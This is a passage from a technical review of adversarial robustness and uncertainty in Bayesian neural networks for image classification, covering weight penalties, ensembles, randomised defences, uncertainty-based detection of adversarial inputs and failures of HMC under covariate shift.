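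For a very wide network with one hidden layer, kernel ridge regression amounts to fixing the first-layer weights at random values and training only the output weights, with a penalty. The leftover first-layer weights differ between hidden units, and their effects cancel within a single network. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks may also benefit partly from their limit, because the off-manifold gradients of ordinary networks also shrank with width in their test on a line. But width alone is not enough, because the lower bound that Melamed and colleagues proved for networks without a penalty depends on the share of hidden units that are active, not on their number.

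### What a weight penalty does

For flat data, a penalty on all the weights of a fully connected network gives a stronger guarantee than averaging over the posterior. The training predictions do not depend on the off-manifold weights $W_\perp$, so the penalty sets them to zero. If $v$ is an off-manifold direction, then $Wv = 0$ and

$$W(x + hv) = Wx \quad \text{for every distance } h.$$

The output therefore stays the same however far the attacker moves the input off the manifold. The posterior average is guaranteed to have zero slope only at the manifold, and its prediction can still reverse farther away. In the test on a line, a standard network trained to convergence with a penalty would have had an off-manifold gradient of exactly zero at every width, smaller than that of any HMC network.

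The standard networks in the published comparisons probably had no weight penalty. The hyperparameter tables of Bortolussi and colleagues list these networks' learning rate, width, activation function, number of layers and number of epochs, but no weight penalty. The tables in the supplement to the 2020 paper, *Additional theory background and proofs*, don't list one either. The Bayesian networks had a prior, which may have given them an advantage that a weight penalty could also have given the standard networks.

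Adding the matching penalty might not have been enough. The standard network in the journal's comparison trained for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.05. Assuming batches of 128 images (9,375 training steps) and a loss averaged over 60,000 images, the penalty matching a standard normal prior would shrink untouched weights by less than 1% over the whole run. With a prior variance of 1/784, the same training would reduce them to about 0.2% of their initial size. A fair test would therefore need to check that these weights have disappeared.

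Better penalties may still make little difference on images, where the data are curved and many harmful directions are ones the network has learned.

### Ensembles with different random starts

A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper by Carbone and colleagues asked how deep ensembles fit into the theory and suggested them as a baseline. The paper's supplement includes this comparison on 1,000 MNIST digits.

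| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 97.7% | 21.2% | 1.45% |
| Deep ensemble of 100 | 99.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| Variational inference | 96.1% | 90.0% | 89.8% |

According to the code description by Carbone and colleagues, the ensemble members shared an architecture but started from different random weights and saw the training images in different orders. The supplement concludes that averaging over these differences is not enough for robustness. This conclusion is well supported for this ensemble, because the attacks on it succeeded.

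The variational network's lead is much less certain. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) trained variational networks based on the same work, with the same learning rates and numbers of epochs. The probability of the correct class often effectively reached 1, so they couldn't calculate gradients and had to attack the scores instead. If the variational network in the supplement had the same problem, PGD would have left many images unchanged, and the network's 89.8% would be weak evidence of robustness. The standard network and the ensemble evidently had usable gradients.

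Despite the ensemble's failure, random starts do produce the same cancellation as a posterior when the data are flat and the network is fully connected. Training without a penalty leaves $W_\perp$ at its random starting value, so the finite-width argument for the posterior also applies to random starts, and the off-manifold gradient averages to zero over them. An ensemble of 100 networks reduces the typical size of the remaining gradient by a factor of ten.

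The theory of very wide networks leads to the same result. Under the scaling that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied in 2018, training to convergence on squared error turns a starting function $f_0$ into

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $K$ is now a kernel that describes how training changes the network. The starting function has mean zero, so averaging over starts leaves $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$. This is kernel regression without a ridge penalty, and for fully connected networks its off-manifold slope on flat data is again zero. The members all fit the training data and differ mainly away from them, so a deep ensemble varies off the manifold.

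The failure more likely occurred because the attack followed slopes that all members had learned. The tested networks were also convolutional. Each first-layer filter covers only a small patch of the image, and patches from thousands of digits probably vary in every direction the filter can respond to. Few first-layer weights would then keep their random starting values, so averaging over an ensemble or a posterior would have little to cancel in that layer.

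### Ensembles with resampled data

A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a different random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Carbone and colleagues argue that such an ensemble cannot protect a network because resampling produces variation along the data manifold, not at right angles to it. They offer this explanation only for the bootstrap, not for deep ensembles.

Averaging cannot cancel the weight components outside the subspace containing the training data if all ensemble members start from the same weights and have no weight penalty. Every resampled dataset lies in that subspace, so every member keeps the same initial values for these components. If the members start from different random weights, the components differ and can cancel. If the members have a weight penalty and train to convergence, the components shrink to zero.

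The experiment that Carbone and colleagues cite does not test this explanation. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) used the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues in 500 dimensions, but their attack kept every input on its own sphere, so it could find only errors on the manifold. Their model, a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, can represent the correct boundary and was trained on 1,000 points.

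For each method, they drew an ensemble of 1,000 members and searched for the input to which it gave the highest probability of the wrong class. They then drew a second ensemble of the same size by the same method and tested it on the inputs found for the first. "Markov chain" in the table means slice sampling, which, like HMC, approaches the true posterior.

| Method | Average confidence in the correct class | Worst error found | Same inputs, new ensemble |
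|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Markov chain | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Markov chain, prior suited to the symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

This is the clearest case in which posterior averaging achieved something that a weight penalty and a bootstrap ensemble did not. But with the ordinary prior, the worst error was still above 0.5, so the averaged prediction got that input wrong, although with low confidence. The error fell below 0.5 when Bekasov and Murray used a prior that lets the weights share a common mean, as they do in the true solution. They acknowledge that they used their knowledge of the problem to choose this prior. The model had only 500 input weights and no hidden layers, so the result may not apply to neural networks.

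The last column suggests that the attack partly exploited particular draws. At an input chosen in advance, the average of 1,000 independent draws should have a standard deviation of less than 0.02, far smaller than the fall from 0.558 to 0.205. The fall may be this large because the attacker optimised the input against one set of draws, or because successive draws were correlated. The results for bootstrap ensembles barely changed, so their errors came from the training method rather than the particular members.

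### Fresh draws as an obstacle to the attacker

If a network uses new weight draws for each prediction, the attacker has to compute the attack on one set of draws and hope that it works on another. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, derived a condition for such an attack to fail. Let $f_y$ and $f_c$ be the averaged scores of the correct class and a wrong class on the draws used for prediction. If the scores are linear in the input, an attack $\delta$ fails exactly when, for every wrong class $c$ with $\cos\alpha_c > 0$,

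$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \frac{f_y(x) - f_c(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x (f_y - f_c) \rVert_2\,\cos\alpha_c}.$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the angle between the attack and the direction that reduces the margin $f_y - f_c$ fastest. If the margin is 1 and its gradient has length 2, a perfectly aligned attack needs a length of 0.5. At an angle of 60 degrees, it needs a length of 1. At 90 degrees or more, the attack can't reach class $c$ at any length.

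In high dimensions, noisy estimates of a gradient can easily be nearly at right angles to one another. Let $\mu$ be the average margin gradient over all draws and $\tau^2$ the total variance of a single draw's gradient, summed over the inputs. If the attacker averages $A$ draws, each unit of attack length reduces the margin by about

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2 / (A \lVert\mu\rVert^2)}}$$

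on average. With $\tau = 10\lVert\mu\rVert$, an attack computed from one draw has 10% of the maximum effect. This rises to 71% with 100 draws and 95% with 1,000.

The number of draws used for prediction does not appear in the formula because its two effects offset each other. More draws align the prediction gradient better with the attack but also make it shorter. Däubener and Fischer also found that the number of draws made little difference in practice. A Bayesian network's accuracy under attack was 35.8% with one prediction draw and 36.5% with 100.

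They also argue that more attack draws can never fully remove the benefit of randomness, because the prediction draws remain unpredictable. This is true of an attack on one particular set of prediction draws. But as $A$ grows, the attack approaches the full slope $\lVert\mu\rVert$ of the exact average, which is enough against a model that averages many draws. The lasting protection comes from a small $\mu$, and fresh randomness mainly hinders an attacker who uses too few draws.

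Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked such defences in 2018 by averaging over the model's randomness. Like the corrected attacks on Bayesian networks, their attack uses several draws at each step and follows the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. According to Däubener and Fischer's summary, accuracy under attack drops severely once the attacker uses more draws. Feng and colleagues used ten draws at each of 40 steps, or 400 in all.

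An attacker can sometimes use a single network instead of these draws. Däubener and colleagues set each weight to its mean under the variational posterior and attacked the resulting network with FGSM. Against the full Bayesian network, this attack was about as effective as one averaged over five draws on MNIST or seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for five draws. So the draws must share much of their vulnerability with the mean-weight network. Däubener and colleagues describe the remaining effect of sampling as gradient masking.

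### Randomness without a posterior

Däubener and Fischer also tested whether the random weights need to come from Bayesian inference. They trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST with the same architecture and the same type of weight distribution. One used variational inference, while the other adjusted the distribution to maximise the likelihood, without a prior. They attacked both networks with a single gradient step of Euclidean length 1.5, computed from 100 draws of the weights.

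| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Standard deviation of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 85.2% | 36.5% | 0.032 |
| Maximum likelihood | 85.7% | 48.0% | 0.096 |

The non-Bayesian network was more robust, and its gradients varied three times as much between draws. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where a network that dropped 60% of its units kept 47.0% accuracy and one that dropped 30% kept 42.8%. These results suggest that the amount of variation matters more than whether it represents a posterior. However, masked gradients may have raised the scores, because the attacks took only one step and Däubener and Fischer report highly confident predictions for both Fashion-MNIST networks.

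Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, then added Gaussian noise to the outputs of its second layer instead of using a distribution over the weights. They measured how these outputs changed when they attacked the training images, and made the noise largest in the directions in which they changed most. They froze the early layers and retrained the later ones on clean images with the noise switched on.

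One comparison used noise with no correlations between units, and another used noise of equal strength in every unit. The average variance per unit was the same in all three cases. The table gives accuracy at an attack radius of 0.16. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | Correlated noise | Uncorrelated noise | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-type, one step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
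| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The types of noise had equal variance, so the differences between their effects must come from the direction of the noise. Preble and colleagues got similar protection when they shaped the noise using images with random pixel noise instead of attacks. But stronger noise reduced accuracy on clean images.

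These accuracies may be too high, because Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging the attack gradients over noise draws, which is the standard way to attack a random model. Noise during retraining may also have widened the margins between classes, which would help even if the noise did not hide gradients from the attacker. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of hiding gradients. Conventional adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training set, did better than the noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under PGD at a radius of 0.1.

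## Can a Bayesian network's uncertainty expose an adversarial input?

A misclassified input does less harm if the system can recognise it as suspect and refer it to a person. In 2017 and 2018, several groups proposed using the disagreement between posterior draws to detect such inputs. Attackers have since defeated most of these detectors by finding changes to the input that make the draws agree on the wrong class, though HMC on MNIST is a partial exception.

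### Why the draws might disagree

Networks sampled from the posterior make similar predictions near the training data, which constrain them all, but their predictions can vary more elsewhere. If an attack pushes an image off the data manifold, their predictions for that image should therefore differ. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, treat this disagreement as a substitute for measuring the image's distance from the manifold directly. Direct measurement works poorly because differences in pixel values don't reliably show how similar two images look.

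A detector has to separate disagreement from ordinary doubt, such as doubt about a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ is $\mathcal{H}[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. The entropy of the averaged prediction, or total uncertainty, splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big[\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\, \mathcal{H}\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathcal{I}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

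Data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual draws. The remainder, $\mathcal{I}$, is the measure of epistemic uncertainty that the same two researchers used in their proof about idealised models. The table shows three cases with two classes and two draws.

| Probability of class A in each draw | Averaged prediction | Total | Data | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
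| 99% and 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same whether two draws of the network's weights are both undecided or each is sure of a different class. Smith and Gal showed the practical difference between total and epistemic uncertainty by blending MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives an overlay that resembles no real digit, while moving between them in a compressed space learned by another network gives plausible intermediate shapes. Total uncertainty rose for both kinds of blend, but epistemic uncertainty peaked only for the overlays.

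The last row of the table shows the outcome an attacker wants. Data uncertainty cannot be negative, so epistemic uncertainty can never exceed the total. If an attack raises the averaged probability of the wrong class to 99%, epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.08 bits, however far the image lies from the manifold. Smith and Gal derive this bound. An attacker who aims only for a confident error therefore also reduces the disagreement that a detector relies on.

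Draws also agree on any pattern they have all learned from the data, such as the slope along the axis in the two-weight model. An attack that exploits such a pattern hardly increases their disagreement.

### Dropout detectors and the first attack on them

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) passed each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured the variance of the predictions. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance approximates epistemic uncertainty. The table gives the share of attacked images with a higher variance than their originals. The iterative attack is a variant of PGD.

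| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterative, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterative, continued well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Variance was a good indicator when the attack stopped near the decision boundary. When the attack continued past it on CIFAR-10, variance did not rise for 96% of the images. The full detector still caught most of these because it also checked whether the last hidden layer's output was typical of the predicted class. Its overall AUC was 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

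Other early results were also favourable, but came from weak tests. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST and found that uncertainty rose under attack in all of them, much as it did under random noise. They correctly attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, but used only FGSM. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reports that the entropy of dropout networks could identify adversarial images, but adds that the problem needed much more research.

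In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then tested ten detectors, including the dropout detector, against an attacker who knew about them. The dropout detector caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it by merging the classifier and the detector into one function and attacking that. The detector still caught 60% of the images, because its variance score depends on probabilities, which gave the optimiser gradients of very uneven size.

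Their second attempt targeted the draws. They fixed $K$ dropout networks, each with different units switched off, and minimised the sum of their losses,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_j(x'),$$

where $\ell_j(x')$ is low when network $j$ assigns the altered image $x'$ to the attacker's chosen class. If enough networks agree on that class, new dropout draws will probably agree too, and the variance stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed larger changes, with an average Euclidean length of 3.68 on MNIST instead of 2.05. On CIFAR-10 the length grew fivefold to 1.1, which was still invisible to a human observer. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken.

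The MNIST attack also fooled a second network, trained on different images, 90% of the time. The changes therefore exploited weaknesses that separately trained networks share, and disagreement between draws of a single network is unlikely to reveal them.

### Is dropout to blame?

Dropout only crudely approximates the posterior, so better approximations might not fail in the same way. Smith and Gal took this view, and found that combining several dropout networks with different random initializations removed some of the "holes" in dropout's uncertainty mentioned earlier.

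Gaussian processes provide a useful comparison, because they are the limit of very wide Bayesian networks and their uncertainty varies more smoothly. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, reported that even simple thresholds on this uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. A year later the same group attacked the uncertainty directly. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfied two conditions:

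$$\text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x).$$

The attack fooled the Gaussian process every time, although confidence in the wrong class often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. The condition on uncertainty barely increased the size of the change to the image. For telling 3s from 8s, the average change per pixel was 0.030 with the condition and 0.029 without it.

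These examples also fooled a Bayesian neural network, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. When the attack images came from a standard network instead, the Bayesian network was usually uncertain about the ones it misclassified. A detector may therefore look effective only because the attacker used a non-Bayesian model. The experiment was small, with two classes per task and 750 training examples, but its results make it less likely that dropout alone caused the failures.

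### The cats-and-dogs result

Smith and Gal also tested detection on large photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network pretrained on other images, added dropout before a new final layer and averaged 20 passes. Epistemic uncertainty gave an AUC between 0.66 and 0.73 for iterative attacks and at most 0.56 for one-step attacks. Total uncertainty gave only 0.05 to 0.07 for iterative attacks, so the network was almost always more confident about an attacked image than an ordinary one.

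Even the favourable figures were modest, and Feng and colleagues found that errors in the code had inflated them. The ordinary images in this test included some with random noise. The code clipped the noisy images' pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1. This made the noisy images look almost alike, and the network assigned them very low epistemic uncertainty. If half of the ordinary images were noisy and the detector ranked all of them below every attacked image, an overall AUC of 0.71 would correspond to only 0.42 against clean photographs, which is worse than guessing.

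The code also left the normalisation layers in training mode. Because clean, noisy and attacked images went through the network in separate batches, the detector could partly separate the groups using batch statistics. The double softmax described earlier made the attack weaker than intended.

After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, rejecting the most uncertain images did not improve accuracy, and epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty. They then built a stronger attack that first fools the network with dropout switched off, then lowers the network's uncertainty over 40 steps. This attack cut accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

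Some later detectors are Bayesian only in a looser sense. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) describes a detector that compares the outputs of several hidden layers, and reports that it outperforms competing methods. Feng and colleagues exclude this method because it adds Gaussian noise to the weights of a standard network instead of inferring a posterior.

### Rejecting the most uncertain inputs

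In selective prediction, a system does not classify any input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Feng and colleagues tested their own networks this way on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They measured accuracy on the images that remained after rejecting the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, then averaged the results to get the average selective accuracy.

Suppose the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Accuracy then starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are rejected. Feng and colleagues give its average accuracy as 87.5%. Random rejection averages 50%. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first and averages 12.5%.

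The figures of 87.5% and 12.5% treat the accuracy curves as straight lines. In fact, a perfect detector that has rejected a share $r$ of the images, up to one half, has an accuracy of $0.5/(1-r)$. The exact limits are therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 84.7\% \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 15.3\%.$$

The next table gives average selective accuracy for the four-layer convolutional networks. The combined attack takes 40 PGD steps to cause an error and then 40 more to lower total uncertainty, all within the radii used in the accuracy tests.

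| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, combined | Fashion, FGSM | Fashion, PGD | Fashion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Variational inference | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |

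(Some FGSM scores exceed 84.7% because the networks still classified part of the attacked images correctly.)

Under FGSM, uncertainty helped all four methods detect attacked images, which agrees with the early favourable reports. Under PGD, which targets only accuracy, the three methods that need less computation did well below chance at detection. They were more certain about attacked images than clean ones, as expected from an attack that produces confident errors. On CIFAR-10, they scored about 20% under the combined attack.

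### What the HMC result may mean

On MNIST, HMC scored 60% under the combined attack, which is above chance, while the methods that need less computation scored between 18% and 27%. Feng and colleagues' summary of these results, that all methods fail and come quite close to the minimum, is therefore not true of HMC on MNIST. Their discussion notes that the methods needing less computation were less robust on this measure, but does not examine why.

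One explanation is that HMC represents the posterior better. Its draws may differ from one another in ways that the other methods miss, which would make it harder to find an input change that leads every draw to the same wrong prediction, as the original idea predicts. Much of the evidence against detection would then be about poor approximations of the posterior.

The attack on HMC may also have been too weak. It used ten draws per step, which was enough to cut accuracy below 1%, but making all 100 prediction draws agree on a wrong answer is harder. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more draws, but an attacker with full access could use all 100 stored draws.

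The HMC network's small training set may also have mattered. It had 10,000 images, and the settings for the other methods list no such limit. The HMC network was also less confident in general. On clean digits, the average negative log-probability of the correct label was 0.20 for HMC and at most 0.02 for the others. Under the combined attack, it was 4.5 for HMC and 10.0 to 10.8 for the others. A smaller training set could account for some of this lower confidence even if inference were no better. The detection tests didn't include a standard network, so it is unclear whether one trained on the same images would have done equally well.

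On Fashion-MNIST, the methods ranked in the same order, with HMC best, but at 41% it was worse than random rejection. A detector based on its uncertainty would have discarded clean images more readily than attacked ones. The tests also used only one attack radius per dataset. Repeating them with smaller radii and with all 100 draws in the attack would show whether the MNIST advantage is real.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

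An attack can succeed without causing a wrong label. Many systems use uncertainty to reject foreign inputs, such as a picture of a shoe sent to a digit classifier. An attacker can lower the network's uncertainty about a foreign input so that the system accepts it, or raise its uncertainty about ordinary inputs so that the system rejects them.

Feng and colleagues tested the first kind of attack on MNIST networks by mixing digits with an equal number of clothing pictures. Every answer for a clothing picture counts as wrong, so average selective accuracy has the same scale as before. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84%, close to the best possible score. When PGD altered only the clothing pictures to lower the networks' uncertainty about them, HMC fell to 47% and the others to between 15% and 20%. On CIFAR-10 mixed with photographs of house numbers, the attack lowered the three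 cheaper methods from around 80% to 15%. They rejected nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs before any of the house numbers.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* presents a more general method that can either raise or lower uncertainty. The attacker chooses a target for the averaged prediction, then changes the input to bring the prediction closer to it, using posterior samples to estimate the gradient. Uncertainty rises if the target gives all ten classes equal probability and falls if it gives one class all the probability. The experiment used a small variational network trained on MNIST, with pictures of the letters A to J as out-of-distribution inputs.

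Raising uncertainty on digits was easier than lowering it on letters. With a maximum Euclidean change of 0.5, either attack nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the image alters each pixel by less than 0.02.

The same paper attacks entire predictive distributions in regression, where the model predicts a number. The attacker aims to double the predicted mean and quadruple the variance. The table shows the remaining distance to that target, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for Bayesian linear regression on three datasets.

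| Data | No attack | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Energy use of buildings | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| California house prices | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In a small Bayesian neural network that predicts wine quality, a change of length 0.7 to the input raised the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. The variance also rose, so in this case the attack made the prediction wrong and less certain.

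An experiment with two input features shows when an attacker can raise uncertainty. With 1,000 training points and independent features, the attack had little effect because most of the remaining uncertainty was noise in the data, which doesn't depend on the input. With ten training points, the attack worked by moving inputs away from the data. It also worked with 1,000 points when the features had a correlation of 0.98, which leaves one direction that the data barely cover. Posterior uncertainty responds to movement in such directions, as the off-manifold idea assumes, but an attacker who wants low uncertainty can instead use directions that the data cover.

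### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Feng and colleagues point to a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr, who showed how to turn a robust detector of attacks into a robust classifier, even though detecting an attack seems easier than recovering the right label.

Suppose a detector accepts every clean image, and the network classifies them all correctly. Suppose also that if a clean image is changed by at most $\epsilon$, either the detector rejects the altered image or the network still labels it correctly. If an attacker changes a clean image by at most $\epsilon/2$, we can recover the correct label by searching all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and using the network's label for that image. The search must succeed because the clean original lies within this distance. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so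 the network's label for it is correct.

The search would take far too much computation to be practical, so the result does not rule out an efficient detector where no efficient robust classifier is known. But if a detector can catch every attack of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then a classifier robust at 4/255 exists. Feng and colleagues conclude that claims of reliable detection need the same scrutiny as claims of robust classification.

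## What happens when inputs are corrupted or come from a different source?

Most changes to a network's inputs occur without an attacker. A camera lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone applies a model trained on one country's satellite images to another country's. A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, that leaves the distribution of labels for each input, $p(y \mid x)$, the same.

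In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues were surprised to find that deep ensembles, and even a cruder sampler, performed better on corrupted photographs than HMC did. Bayesian networks seem well suited to such inputs, since posterior draws should disagree about unfamiliar data. Later the same year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced HMC's failure to directions in weight space that the training data leave undetermined. The cancellation of attack gradients depends on the same directions.

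### How far accuracy falls

On clean CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer HMC network was more than five percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. But at the strongest level of pixelation, the HMC network classified 44% of images correctly and the MAP solution 69%, even though a person can still recognise the pixelated images easily.

To study the problem more widely, Izmailov and colleagues used two smaller networks, for which HMC takes hours on eight accelerator chips. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other was a small convolutional network. They tested both on MNIST-C, which adds blur, fog, stripes and other corruptions to MNIST digits. The table shows some of the results for the fully connected network.

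| Test images | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Change of scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

A shortage of draws cannot explain HMC's losses. Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 1,200 raised its accuracy only from 22.3% to 23.4% on brightened digits and from 34.8% to 38.0% on striped digits.

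HMC also did poorly with the convolutional network, where an ensemble of ten standard networks beat the HMC versions on every type of corrupted digit. On brightness and fog, HMC with a Laplace prior (more peaked at zero than a Gaussian, with heavier tails) did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. HMC came closest to the ensemble when the corruption only moved, rotated, sheared or resized the digit.

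Results were more mixed when the images came from another source. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST classified photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, cropped and converted to greyscale, HMC scored nearly 20 points below both the MAP solution and the ensemble. With fully connected networks, all the methods scored about the same. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from the STL-10 dataset, HMC beat the MAP solution but was well behind the ensemble.

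HMC also beat the MAP solution in a test of spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in training but not when the model is used. Ten pixels added to the training images indicated the class, but the test images lacked this clue.

| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |

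The convolutional networks' gains here seem to come from averaging, since the ensemble gained even more than HMC. Networks may differ in how much they rely on the false clue.

### Weights on dead pixels

Some pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example. Izmailov and colleagues call them dead pixels. Suppose that pixel $i$ is always zero, and that the prior treats the weight $w_{ij}$ from this pixel to hidden unit $j$ as independent of all the other weights. Their lemma states that the posterior then factorises:

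$$p(W \mid D) = p(W_{\text{rest}} \mid D)\; p(w_{ij}).$$

This weight is always multiplied by zero during training, so it keeps its prior distribution, like the unused weight in the two-weight model, and each posterior draw gives it a new random value. The MAP solution instead sets the weight to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual priors.

A random weight on a pixel has no effect as long as the pixel stays black. If fog or noise brightens the pixel, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies the new value by a random weight and passes the result to the next layer, whereas the MAP network ignores the pixel.

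### A worked example

Take a ReLU unit that receives 1 on a clean image and therefore outputs 1. Now let 100 dead pixels take the value 0.3, and let their weights have variance 1. Together they add random noise of variance $100 \times 0.3^2 = 9$, or a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3. The mean output over the posterior is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 + \sigma z)\big] = \Phi(1/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(1/\sigma) \approx 1.76,$$

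where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are its distribution function and density. The noise itself has mean zero, but the unit cuts off the negative values and keeps the positive ones. In 37% of the draws the unit outputs nothing at all, so the signal from the digit is lost. A MAP network still outputs 1.

| Dead pixels | New value | Standard deviation of the noise | Mean output | Draws with zero output |
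|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.00003 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.08 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.76 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.93 | 43% |
| 700 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 3.69 | 45% |

The top row is consistent with the cancellation theorem. Close to the data, the effects of random weights cancel almost perfectly, so the mean output hardly changes. Farther away they no longer cancel, because the unit is nonlinear. For strong noise, the mean output is roughly $0.5 + 0.4\sigma$, and $\sigma$ grows with the square root of the number of undetermined directions.

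This damage doesn't require an attacker. The weights on dead pixels are equally likely to point in any direction, so only the length of the change matters, and a random pattern shifts the mean as much as a chosen one of the same length.

Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/100 on MNIST, much smaller than a weight variance of 1, but their Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 3. If that is on the scale of the network's inputs, 100 dead pixels with this smaller variance again add noise with a standard deviation of about 3.

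They also prove a more drastic result for large enough corruptions. As the value of a dead pixel grows, it swamps everything else in the image, and each draw predicts a class that depends only on its weights, unless two classes are tied. The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded. A Gaussian prior violates this assumption, but cutting off its far tails would satisfy it with little practical effect.

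Bayesian linear regression does not have this problem, because its mean prediction equals the MAP prediction for every input. Only its uncertainty grows away from the training data. The two-weight model from the cancellation argument behaves the same way.

### From dead pixels to any linear dependence

Real images contain few pixels that never change, but the lemma extends to every exact linear relation among the inputs. Suppose that all the training inputs satisfy

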